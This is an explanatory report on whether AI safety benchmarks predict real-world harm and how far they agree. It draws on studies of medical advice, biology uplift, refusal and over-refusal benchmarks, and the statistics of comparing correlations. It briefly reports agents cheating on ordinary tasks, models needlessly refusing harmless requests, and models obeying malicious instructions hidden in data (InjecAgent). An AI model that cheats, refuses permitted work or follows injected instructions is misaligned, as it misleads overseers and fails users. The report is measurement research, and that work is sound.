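Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so the company also ran a test with WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues used 100,000 of these chats and picked the better of two models 63.9% of the time. Their forecast rates were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations.

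Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended this test to five OpenAI models. Across all models and categories, the rates predicted from WildChat had a correlation of 0.65 with the actual rates. When they ranked the five models within each of 18 categories, the predicted and actual rankings had an average correlation of 0.57. For comparison, a ranking of five models that is correct except for swapping first and third place has a correlation of 0.60 with the true ranking.

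This is probably the most relevant figure so far for ranking models, because it excludes differences between categories. It is also good evidence that the method detects real differences between models, since chance alone would very rarely produce such a high average. But the models all come from one company and GPT-5 was again the judge, so the figure may not hold for comparisons between companies.

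For the six categories most closely tied to tool use or long tasks, the method's errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. Old chat logs contain few examples of this kind of use, which is a growing part of what people do with AI.

Sheahan and Carroll did not estimate a ceiling for the 0.57, but OpenAI could estimate one by splitting each model's real conversations in half and comparing how the models rank in each half. If the two rankings were only moderately similar, 0.57 might be close to the best possible result. Rare categories would probably have the lowest ceilings, because a few cases can change the ranking.

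### Quality scores and sales

Another approach is to choose an outcome that takes almost no judgment to measure. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used completed payments to a Chinese matchmaking service that sells subscriptions to parents seeking partners for their adult children. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, rated 60 conversations between parents and human sales staff on seven qualities. The parents in 25 of these conversations had bought a subscription.

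| Quality | Rank correlation with a sale |
|---|---|
| Finding out what the customer needs | 0.37 |
| Pacing the conversation well | 0.35 |
| Remembering earlier parts of the conversation | 0.02 |
| Weighted average of all seven | 0.27 |

The average predicted sales less well than the two best qualities because it included others that had little to do with sales. A safety benchmark that averages many kinds of failure could lose predictive power in the same way. Reweighting the qualities based on a small pilot study raised the correlation from 0.27 to 0.35.

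Noise probably does not explain the low correlation. With 25 sales in 60 conversations, no score could have a rank correlation above 0.85 with the outcome. Chen and colleagues did not measure how consistent the judge was, but even a reliability of only 0.50 would lower that maximum to about 0.60. The observed correlation was 0.27, and its 95% interval, roughly 0.02 to 0.49, is entirely below 0.60.

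The correlation would be much lower in the service's everyday traffic, because only 319 of 59,316 conversations ended in a recorded sale. At that rate, even a perfect score's correlation could not exceed about 0.13. If this score separated buyers from non-buyers as well as it did in the sample, its correlation would be about 0.04.

The study does not show that the scores could predict a sale in advance. The judge read the whole conversation, including the customer's replies, so an eager customer could have made the salesperson look skilful. The pilot also mixed human staff with an AI agent. Across its 14 conversations, those that ended without a sale had the higher average score (2.70, compared with 2.48). The AI agent handled ten of the 14 and scored well on memory but sold nothing, while people made all three sales. When the researchers studied human staff alone, higher scores were associated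 with more sales. A study of safety benchmarks that mixed two very different kinds of AI product could mislead in the same way.

A sale is also a poor measure of what is good for the customer. Of the successful conversations the researchers examined, half showed a loss of trust after the purchase, and 43% mentioned a refund.

### Medical advice

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of 300,000 medical interactions, *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, in which over 6,000 American nurses and doctors assessed calls with an AI agent that handles patient education and follow-up. The study tracks the error rates of successive versions of this one product but does not test whether benchmark scores predict them. Hippocratic AI, the company that ran the assessment, also makes the agent (Bhimani, 2025).

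Its results show why a single accuracy figure can mislead. The share of correct advice rose with every version, from about 80% to 96.8%, 98.8% and then 99.4%. The reported rate of errors that could cause severe harm rose from 0.06% to 0.10% before falling to zero. Errors that rare are hard to measure, so the rise may be chance, but a benchmark that tracked only overall accuracy would not have shown it.

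A randomised trial tests the link between benchmark and outcome much more directly. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches. The researchers also gave the problems directly to the models and to simulated patients, which were language models playing a person asking for advice.

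| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real people using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People without a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as those with one, and they were better at naming a relevant condition. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out information the model needed. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but many users did not include that condition in their final answer.

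Bean and colleagues then checked whether a benchmark could have predicted these results. They took 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions, and compared the models' scores with users' results across 30 combinations of model and medical problem. Scores and user results were largely uncorrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the answer right.

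The researchers did not estimate a ceiling on the correlation, but a rough estimate is possible. Some of the medical problems had only 6 or 10 matching questions. If the models' true accuracy was about 80%, the sampling error would average about 10 percentage points across the ten problems. With around 60 answers per combination, the error in the users' results would be about 6 points. If both sets of results had a standard deviation of 15 points, their reliabilities would be about 0.57 and 0.83, and the ceiling would be 0.69. Under these assumptions, noise would have noticeably weakened the correlation but could not have eliminated a strong one.

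Simulated patients gave highly consistent results but poorly predicted how accurate real people would be. On the level of care, 26 of the 30 combinations gave either 0% or 100% accuracy across ten runs. Yet a 10-point rise in the simulated patients' accuracy went with a rise of only 2 or 3 points among real people. For naming a condition, the two groups' accuracy was unrelated. More runs would not have improved the predictions, because the simulated patients did not behave like real ones.

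This trial measures something closer to harm than any labelled conversation does, since staying at home when you need an ambulance can kill you. But the participants were not ill, and people who are frightened or in pain may use a chatbot differently. The models date from 2024. Newer ones have more medical knowledge, but a higher MedQA score can't show whether their users would do better.

### Novices in a laboratory

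The fear about biological weapons is that AI could help untrained people do dangerous work. On written tests, it seems to help a lot. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate on biology benchmarks as novices with only the internet. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 27.7%, while those with only the internet scored 5.1%.

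*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this kind of help carries over to practical work. In the study, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with some of their safeguards switched off.

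The main outcome was completing the three central tasks, which 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%) did. The ratio is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore gives good evidence against a fourfold gain like the one on written tests, but it can't rule out that AI doubles the chance of success.

Other measures were more favourable to AI. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and 69% of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the group without AI. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models were good at step-by-step instructions but often gave wrong genetic sequences and materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful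 source.

The two studies had different participants and tasks, so the gap between their results is only a rough measure of how far the benchmarks overstate the help models give. It also can't be used to calculate a correlation or an upper bound, because participants in the laboratory could switch freely between models, and the trial gives one result for all the models combined. To find out whether models with higher biology scores give more practical help, researchers would need a separate group for each model. Since only about 1 in 17 participants finished, each group would have to be far larger than the groups in this trial. Counting intermediate steps instead of completed workflows would provide more information per participant, and would probably be the cheapest way to make the outcome measure more reliable.

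## How far safety benchmarks disagree with one another

Researchers can compare safety benchmarks with one another without harm data, so noise in harm records does not affect the comparison. The ceiling on the correlation between two benchmarks follows the same formula as the ceiling with a harm record, but uses only the benchmarks' reliabilities. If both reliabilities are 0.80, the ceiling is 0.80, compared with 0.54 between such a benchmark and the harm record in the running example. A correlation of 0.45 would therefore be close to the ceiling with the harm record but far below the ceiling with another benchmark. Noise alone would reduce a perfect correlation to 0.20 only if the product of the two reliabilities were 0.04, for example if each were 0.20.

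Reliability here means the consistency of a benchmark's scores across items and reruns with its own judge. Using different judges for two benchmarks counts as a difference in scoring rules, not noise.

An observed correlation between two benchmarks can be low because of random noise, different scoring rules, different concepts, or too few models to measure the correlation accurately. Four studies from 2026 help separate these causes. Desai, Truong and colleagues, in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Khan and Hadfield-Menell paired the prompts from each of five benchmarks with the judges from all five. Wang and colleagues compared tests of AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a study by independent researchers and the UK AI Security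 Institute, collected responses from 192 models on eight benchmarks.

| Study | Models compared | What it can separate | What it can't separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desai and colleagues | 53 | Agreement within a concept from agreement between concepts | Noise from real disagreement |
| Khan and Hadfield-Menell | 13 | Scoring rules from prompts | The judge model from its instructions |
| Wang and colleagues | 18 on three benchmarks | Noise from the choice of items; chance patterns in small groups | Scoring rules from concepts |
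| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 134 in the main analysis | Real patterns from chance patterns in small groups | Scoring rules from concepts |

### Different concepts

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each model an ability and each test item a difficulty and a discrimination, which is how sharply the item separates models of higher and lower ability:

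chance of a safe response = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

"Ability" here means only a tendency to do what the benchmark rewards. A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of responding safely. If its ability is one unit above the difficulty, the chance is 73% for an item with a discrimination of 1 and 95% for an item with a discrimination of 3.

The researchers estimated each model's ability separately on each benchmark, then correlated the results across the 134 models with complete data.

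| Benchmarks | What they test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench and SORRY-Bench | Both test refusal of harmful requests | 0.89 |
| AdvBench and Health-ORSC | Refusal of harmful requests; handling of health requests | 0.58 |
| Do-Not-Answer and TruthfulQA | Refusal of harmful requests; avoiding misconceptions | 0.52 |
| AHB and TruthfulQA | Refusal of harmful requests in altered styles; avoiding misconceptions | −0.56 |
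| HarmBench or SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard | Refusal of harmful requests; answering harmless ones that look harmful | −0.67 to −0.77 |

Some safety benchmarks agree very well. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench had a correlation of 0.89, which is above the ceiling for two benchmarks with reliabilities of 0.80, so they must be more reliable than that or share errors. But the average correlation across all pairs of the eight benchmarks was only 0.10.

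The correlations with OR-Bench-Hard are negative because it rewards answering, while benchmarks like HarmBench reward refusing. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on HarmBench and fail every item on OR-Bench-Hard, so both benchmarks could be accurate despite the negative correlation. Desai and colleagues found the same pattern, with an average correlation of −0.42 between tests of refusal and tests of needless refusal.

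Fonseca Rivera and colleagues then used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying factors that could produce the observed correlations. One factor explained 47% of the variation in abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness had a correlation of 0.01 with truthfulness and 0.65 with contextual harm. Some statistical criteria favoured two factors and others favoured three, so the researchers consider it firmly established only that there are at least two.

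Benchmarks with the same stated purpose can also disagree. Desai and colleagues grouped benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure, such as refusal, bias or reasoning. They excluded eight benchmarks, four because the best models scored little better than middling ones and four because scores depended on whether models used the right answer format. In the remaining 48, the average correlation within a concept was 0.29 lower for safety concepts than for capability concepts. Correlations among refusal tests, among bias tests and among tests of detecting unsafe content were often near zero or negative. The gap between safety and capability concepts was larger for newer models, at 0.38, than for models released before October 2024, at 0.21.

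The researchers also used individual answers to test whether a single ability per model could predict its answers on two benchmarks as well as two separate abilities could. Using two abilities raised the AUC by 0.012 for pairs of capability benchmarks meant to measure the same concept, and by 0.032 for such pairs of safety benchmarks. The gain was 0.062 for a refusal test paired with a needless-refusal test.

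BBQ is a bias benchmark, but its accuracy score can also reflect how well a model reasons. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons poorly. Across the 53 models, BBQ's accuracy score was more closely related to reasoning tests than to other bias tests, by an average of 0.15. Yet BBQ was the only bias benchmark that Desai and colleagues found in the release documents for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

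Wang and colleagues expected their benchmarks to disagree because each benchmark tests a different behaviour. R-Judge tests whether models recognise unsafe behaviour, AgentHarm tests whether they carry out harmful tasks, and InjecAgent tests whether they obey malicious instructions hidden in the data they read. The table shows four of the 18 models with scores on all three benchmarks. The safest possible score is 1. The R-Judge column gives the share of harmless records that the model recognised as harmless.

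| Model | R-Judge | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.31 |

Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of all 18 models and the worst R-Judge score. Its AgentHarm score may partly reflect failed attempts, which the benchmark counts as safe.

The study reports a median correlation of 0.22 between benchmarks, but two of the five scores behind that figure come from tests of knowledge and reasoning. Among the three safety benchmarks, the correlations were 0.30 between R-Judge and InjecAgent, 0.02 between R-Judge and AgentHarm, and −0.33 between InjecAgent and AgentHarm. Gringras's rankings also varied with the benchmark.

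### Different scoring rules

The three factors in the item-response study may partly reflect how the benchmarks score responses. All four benchmarks in the refusal group use language models as judges. The two in the contextual-harm group, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, search responses for fixed strings of text. The two in the truthfulness group, TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, use smaller specialised programs. AdvBench and HarmBench are in different groups, even though both test whether models refuse harmful requests. Scoring all eight benchmarks with the same judge would help show how much of the pattern comes from the scoring.

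Desai and colleagues tested the effect of scoring more directly, using benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. They estimated how much more two benchmarks agreed when both used a language model as a judge (a coefficient of 0.53) and when both measured the same concept (−0.06). One judge's quirks probably do not explain the larger coefficient, since several of the benchmarks have their own judge models and replacing the judge on four safety benchmarks left the coefficients essentially unchanged.

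However, this test can't cleanly separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the subject. All the benchmarks in it that used language-model judges were about refusal, and only one refusal benchmark, a multiple-choice test, didn't use one. If refusal is simply unlike reasoning and comprehension, much of the same pattern would appear even if the judges made no difference.

The bias benchmarks give clearer evidence that a benchmark's design affects how it ranks models. Among those that score gender and race bias separately, a benchmark's ranking of models on gender bias was much closer to its own ranking on race bias than to another benchmark's ranking on gender bias. The average difference in correlation was 0.72.

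Khan and Hadfield-Menell tested all 25 combinations of five prompt sets and five scorers, so they could separate the effects of the scorers from those of the prompts. A scorer here is the judge model plus its instructions, scale and threshold. Every scorer graded the same responses, so disagreements between scorers can't come from differences in the models' responses.

Swapping the scorer changed unsafe rates more than swapping the prompts, with a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points across scorers and 9.9 across prompt sets. The scorer mattered more for 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive because there were so few models. These standard deviations also include differences in overall strictness, which don't affect rankings or correlations.

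Rankings remove that problem. Gemma-2 was always among the three safest models, and two models whose refusal training had been removed were always among the four least safe. Models in the middle varied much more in rank. One adapted for finance moved across nine of the 13 positions, depending on the combination of prompts and scorer. The middle ranks matter most to a company choosing between plausible candidates, because it would probably have rejected the least safe models already.

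Agreement also depended on the type of harm. The next table compares the average correlation between different benchmarks' rankings for the same harm with the average correlation between a single benchmark's rankings for different harms.

| Harm | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
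| Financial advice | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

For privacy, a benchmark's ranking was much closer to its own rankings for other harms (0.69) than to another benchmark's privacy ranking. Random noise is unlikely to explain this gap, because it would also lower the 0.69. However, using a single judge may have inflated that figure.

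Khan and Hadfield-Menell read the prompts that divided the scorers most. Some were about how surveillance cameras or data breaches could expose private information, and the scorers differed over whether an explanation without usable steps was unsafe. The benchmarks all draw their harm categories from the usage policies of major AI companies, but they can define a category of the same name differently.

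The high correlations for fraud and adult content may not hold among the models on a customer's shortlist. The 13 models range from cautious ones to ones with no refusal training left, and such a wide range makes high correlations more likely.

A scoring rule can change a ranking even within one benchmark. R-Judge's official score, F1, combines the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct with the share of unsafe records that the model catches. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answered "unsafe" would score

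2 × 0.527 × 1 ÷ (0.527 + 1) = 0.69

That beats five of the 21 models with valid results. R-Judge's correlation with AgentHarm is 0.02 when models are scored on the share of harmless records they recognise, and −0.29 when they are scored on F1.

On InjecAgent, models sometimes produce output that the scorer can't use. Llama-3.1-8B gave usable output on only 116 of 300 items and resisted the attack in 32% of those 116. If unusable output counted as a successful attack, its resistance rate across all 300 items would be 12%. If unusable output counted as safe, the rate would be 74%, slightly higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash's 71%.

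### Random noise

Noise explains little of the disagreement among the agent benchmarks. Wang and colleagues split each benchmark's items into halves and estimated reliabilities of 0.99 for R-Judge's recognition of harmless records, 0.98 for InjecAgent and 0.96 for AgentHarm. The ceiling on the correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm is therefore √(0.99 × 0.96), or about 0.97, but the observed correlation is 0.02. These reliabilities account for the choice of items and random variation between responses, but not for anything that affects a whole run, such as a change in the company's software, because each model ran only once.

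Individual answers can change between runs even when the total score stays stable. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues repeated some tests on the same models, the labels changed on a median of 2.8% of items for Do-Not-Answer and 25% for TruthfulQA, whose scoring program is sensitive to small differences near its threshold. If changes on different items were independent, a 25% rate would typically move a model's score on TruthfulQA's 817 items by less than two percentage points. Changes in the service behind a model's name are harder to average out. One model's labels differed from those of two months earlier on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items, compared with about 2% expected from ordinary variation.

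Noise matters more when nearly every model scores well. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva et al., 2026) found that 67 of 77 models scored above 95% on Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 adversarial prompts. SimpleSafetyTests has only 100 items, so the measured score of a model with a true score of 98% has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. If true scores in a group of good models also had a standard deviation of 1.4 points, the benchmark's reliability for that group would be about 0.50. The ceiling on its correlation with a benchmark of reliability 0.80 would then be 0.63.

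Item response theory can better distinguish models with similar scores because it gives more weight to the items that best separate them. Spagliardi and colleagues found that models scoring 95.7% and 99.9% could differ by nearly five units of ability. They don't use agreement between benchmarks as a test of quality because, they argue, safety benchmarks target different harms rather than a single underlying skill.

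### Too few models

A correlation across a few models can be strong by chance. The table shows the range where 95% of observed correlations would fall if two benchmarks were unrelated.

| Number of models | Range of correlations expected by chance |
|---|---|
| 7 | −0.75 to 0.75 |
| 13 | −0.55 to 0.55 |
| 18 | −0.47 to 0.47 |
| 53 | −0.27 to 0.27 |
| 134 | −0.17 to 0.17 |

Wang and colleagues first tested seven models and found a correlation of −0.64 between R-Judge and AgentHarm, which suggested that agents better at recognising harmless behaviour were more willing to do harmful tasks. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

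Eighteen models are enough to rule out a very strong positive correlation. If the true correlation were at the ceiling of 0.97, a study of this size would almost never find one near zero. The results don't establish that the true correlation is zero, though, because leaving out one developer at a time gave estimates from −0.22 to 0.39.

The ranges in the table are also somewhat too narrow, because they were calculated as if the models were unrelated. In the item-response study, 36 of the 192 models were from Alibaba's Qwen family, and models from one developer often share training data and methods. Desai and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole model families when they calculated their uncertainty.

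### Two current leaderboards

Two public leaderboards measure safety differently. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives each of its tests a separate score. The Safety Index, which the model-comparison company Artificial Analysis launched on 1 December 2026, combines five tests into one score. The company's *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes the method.

| | Gray Swan's tracker | Safety Index |
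|---|---|---|
| Main question | How often do safeguards fail, and how do agents misbehave? | Does the model refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones? |
| Scores | One for each test | One weighted average, with more weight on refusing harmful requests |
| Test items | Private | Four public tests and one of the company's own |
| Models | 54 for chemical and biological misuse; 20 for cheating | 56 |

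The Safety Index deliberately covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy for now. Khan and Hadfield-Menell's results suggest that privacy is one of the areas where benchmarks would disagree most.

The two leaderboards could order the same models differently even if neither contained errors. Suppose model A refuses 99% of harmful requests but answers only 70% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 95% and answers 98%. If refusals counted twice as much as answers, an index of this kind would score A at 89 and B at 96. A test that counted only failures to refuse would put A first. The closest match between the leaderboards is therefore between Gray Swan's misuse tests and the refusal part of the Safety Index, not between their overall rankings.

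Gray Swan's own tests can be compared directly for three recent models. The misuse columns give the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards, and the last column gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task.

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
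| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

All three tests rank the models in the same order, but this is weak evidence that the tests measure the same thing. The two misuse tests use similar attacks, and two unrelated tests would rank three models in the same order one time in six. The two GPT models also differ only slightly in how often they cheat. Reliably detecting a difference between true rates of 0.8% and 1.1% would take about 16,000 independent runs per model.

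Agreement between the two organisations would be useful evidence because Gray Swan writes its own test items and keeps them private, so developers can't train on them. However, Artificial Analysis lists Gray Swan among the partners that supported the risk categories launched with the index, so the organisations are not entirely separate. For cheating, the two leaderboards share at most 20 models, and in a sample that small, unrelated scores could easily have a correlation of 0.4 or −0.4 by chance.

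## What disagreement means when the ceiling is low

When two safety benchmarks rank the same models differently, neither Wang et al. nor Desai et al. treat the disagreement as proof that one benchmark is bad, because benchmarks can measure different behaviours and a safety concept can have several dimensions. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), which tests safety benchmarks on small language models, takes a stricter view. It holds that if two benchmarks cover the same or similar aspects of safety and their rankings conflict, the results are not "decision-useful".

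If two rankings of resistance to jailbreaks conflict, we can learn little from the conflict about whether either ranking predicts harm, and often not much more from a noisy record of harm. The conflict is still a problem for a customer who needs a single ranking.

### Equal validity without agreement

Suppose two benchmarks each have a correlation of 0.40 with an outcome. By the inequality that relates any three correlations, their correlation with each other lies within

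0.40 × 0.40 ± (1 − 0.40²) = 0.16 ± 0.84

which is a range of −0.68 to 1. The two could rank models in the same order or in largely opposite orders, and still predict the outcome equally well.

Two benchmarks can each predict total harm and still be uncorrelated with each other, because harm has several parts. If total harm is the sum of privacy harm and fraud harm, and these are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a perfect measure of either one has a correlation of 0.71 with the total and zero with the other measure.

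Agreement between benchmarks does not show that they are valid either. For example, the refusal tests HarmBench and SORRY-Bench had a correlation of 0.89. If HarmBench had a correlation of 0.40 with some outcome, SORRY-Bench's correlation with it could still be anywhere from −0.06 to 0.77.

Information about noise can narrow these ranges. In the running example, where the ceiling is 0.54, an observed correlation of 0.40 corresponds to a true correlation of about 0.75. If two benchmarks each have a true correlation of 0.75 with the same outcome, their true correlation with each other must be at least 0.11. After allowing for noise in the benchmarks, the observed correlation between them should be between about 0.09 and 0.80. A clearly negative correlation would suggest that chance, shared errors or a bad reliability estimate had distorted one of the figures. However, this reasoning requires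 more accurate correlations than a study of 20 models can provide.

### How little the record can decide

Suppose one benchmark has a true correlation of 0.70 with harm and another has 0.30. Both benchmarks have a reliability of 0.80, and their correlation with each other is 0.20. If all the measures follow bell curves, the benchmarks will give opposite safety rankings for about 44% of model pairs. In those pairs, the record will match the better benchmark only 58% of the time. Even an error-free record would match it only 65% of the time, because the better benchmark is imperfect. A single well-publicised case in which a benchmark was right is therefore very weak evidence that it is the better one.

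Correlations across many models are more informative, but the studies must be large. In the running example, a study of 20 models could easily find a correlation anywhere from about −0.20 to 0.64. Wang and colleagues calculate that a study of 18 models has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if its size is at least 0.62, which is above the ceiling of 0.54. Even if a benchmark's true correlation were perfect, a study of 18 models would fail to detect it about a third of the time.

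The Fisher transformation makes it easier to calculate how many models a study needs. It converts a correlation *r* into

*z* = ½ × ln((1 + *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*))

In repeated studies of *n* models, *z* roughly follows a bell curve with a standard error of 1 ÷ √(*n* − 3). The true correlations of 0.70 and 0.30 lead to expected correlations of 0.38 and 0.16 with the record, and these become 0.395 and 0.162 after the transformation, a gap of 0.233. To have an 80% chance of detecting this gap at the usual 5% significance level, researchers who test the benchmarks on separate groups of models need

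3 + 2 × (2.80 ÷ 0.233)² ≈ 290

models for each benchmark, or about 580 in all. The figure of 2.80 adds 1.96 for the significance level to 0.84 for the 80% chance. The largest study of agreement between safety benchmarks described so far collected responses from 192 models, and nobody has harm records for anything like that number.

### Testing both benchmarks on the same models

Researchers can do better by running both benchmarks on the same models, but they then need a test that allows for the overlap. García-Pérez (2024), in *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?*, simulated ten such tests and found five acceptable. Steiger's test is among them, but García-Pérez prefers the Williams test (named after a different Williams from the OpenAI researcher). If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the benchmarks' correlations with the outcome and *r*₁₂ is their correlation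 with each other, the Williams statistic is

*t* = (*r*₁ − *r*₂) × √((*n* − 3)(1 + *r*₁₂) ÷ (2*R* + *m*²(1 − *r*₁₂)³(*n* − 3) ÷ (*n* − 1)))

where *m* is the average of *r*₁ and *r*₂, and *R* = 1 − *r*₁² − *r*₂² − *r*₁₂² + 2*r*₁*r*₂*r*₁₂. Free software such as *cocor* does the arithmetic.

With 20 models and observed correlations of 0.38, 0.16 and 0.20, *t* is 0.77, below the 2.11 needed for significance. The gap between the two benchmarks' correlations is 0.22 and would need to be about 0.55 to be significant.

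The next table shows how many models it would take to have an 80% chance of telling the two benchmarks apart, using Steiger's formula.

| Correlation between the two benchmarks | Models needed, each tested on both |
|---|---|
| −0.30 | 390 |
| 0 | 300 |
| 0.20 | 240 |
| 0.40 | 185 |
| 0.60 | 125 |

The more closely two benchmarks agree, the easier it is to tell which predicts harm better, because much of the chance variation affects both benchmarks' correlations with harm in the same way and cancels out. The disputes people most want to settle, where the rankings are nearly unrelated or opposed, therefore take the most data to resolve.

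To show that one benchmark predicts harm better than another, we need to test the difference between their correlations with harm. People often declare one better just because its correlation is statistically significant and the other's is not. García-Pérez gives an example from a study of finger lengths and programming grades among 73 students. The correlation was −0.22 for the right hand, which was significant, and −0.13 for the left, which was not. The Williams test gives a *p*-value of 0.46 for the difference, so there was no basis for saying that the correlations differed.

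Harm records are also often skewed because a few models have very high rates. In García-Pérez's simulations, strongly skewed data made even the recommended tests report far too many false differences. Taking logarithms of the rates first would probably help.

### How far to move after a disappointing result

A weak correlation should lower a reader's confidence in a benchmark more when the ceiling is high. Suppose a study of 20 models finds a correlation of 0.10 between a benchmark and a harm record. Before the study, the reader thought the benchmark was equally likely to be good, with a true correlation of 0.70, or poor, with a true correlation of 0.30.

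If the ceiling is 0.54, a good benchmark should produce a correlation of about 0.38, which the Fisher transformation converts to 0.395. The observed correlation of 0.10 converts to 0.100. The standard error is 1 ÷ √17, or 0.243, so the observed value is 1.2 standard errors below the expected one. A bell curve's height *d* standard errors from its centre is *e*^(−*d*²/2) times its peak height, which gives 0.48 here. Repeating the calculation for a poor benchmark and for a ceiling of 0.95 gives the rest of the table.

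| | Ceiling 0.54 | Ceiling 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected correlation if the benchmark is good | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Expected correlation if it is poor | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Height of the curve at 0.10 if it is good | 0.48 | 0.015 |
| Height of the curve at 0.10 if it is poor | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| Odds that it is poor, after starting at even odds | 2 to 1 | 48 to 1 |
| Probability that it is good | 33% | 2% |

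The result nearly rules out a good benchmark under the high ceiling, but under the low one, a reader who began 50% confident that the benchmark was good should drop to 33%. That is a real change but not enough to abandon the benchmark. A reader who began at 80% should end at about 66% under the low ceiling and 8% under the high one.

If a reader does not know which ceiling applies and considered both equally likely beforehand, averaging the heights gives odds of about 3.4 to 1 that the benchmark is poor. The same result also raises the probability of the low ceiling from 50% to 66%, since low correlations are more common when the record is noisy. A disappointing result is therefore a reason to suspect the record somewhat more, but not to treat the low ceiling as certain, which would reduce the odds against the benchmark to 2 to 1.

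### Keep both scores, average them or choose one

The record usually won't identify the better benchmark, so people have to decide what to do with two conflicting scores. Averaging works well if both benchmarks predict the same outcome. Once the scores are on the same scale, the average's correlation with the outcome is

(*r*₁ + *r*₂) ÷ √(2 + 2*r*₁₂)

The table applies this to two benchmarks that each have a correlation of 0.27 with the record.

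| Correlation between the two benchmarks | Correlation of their average with the record |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.28 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 0 | 0.38 |
| −0.30 | 0.45 |

If two benchmarks are equally valid, disagreement between them is a reason to average their scores, because each contributes something the other lacks. Averaging can also be a good hedge when one benchmark is better but it isn't clear which. In the earlier example, the better benchmark has an expected correlation of 0.38 with the record, the worse one 0.16, and their average 0.35. Someone who knew which was better should use it alone, but otherwise averaging is better than picking one at random, which would give 0.27 on average.

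The formula also shows when averaging fails. Tests of refusing harmful requests and tests of answering harmless ones tend to rank models in opposite orders. Suppose low harm correlates at 0.40 with refusal scores and at −0.30 with answering scores, and the two scores correlate at −0.70 with each other. Their average then correlates with low harm at only 0.13, because most of the useful information cancels out. The average might still measure overall quality, but it predicts harm poorly.

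Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also object that a simple average gives extra weight to any behaviour that several similar benchmarks measure, and that it hides the trade-off between refusing too little and refusing too much. For instance, across four tests of refusing harmful requests and one of answering harmless ones, a model that refused everything would average 80%, while a model that refused 75% of harmful requests and answered 95% of harmless ones would average 79%.

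*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a paper on software that reads financial documents, proves that any weighted average of two or more scores can rank one system above another that does better on the most important dimension. For example, if five harms are weighted equally, a model with a safety score of 1 on four of them and 0 on biological weapons averages 0.80, which beats a model that scores 0.75 on all five. The paper's remedy is to check first that each system meets the minimum requirements, then use the average to rank only those that do.

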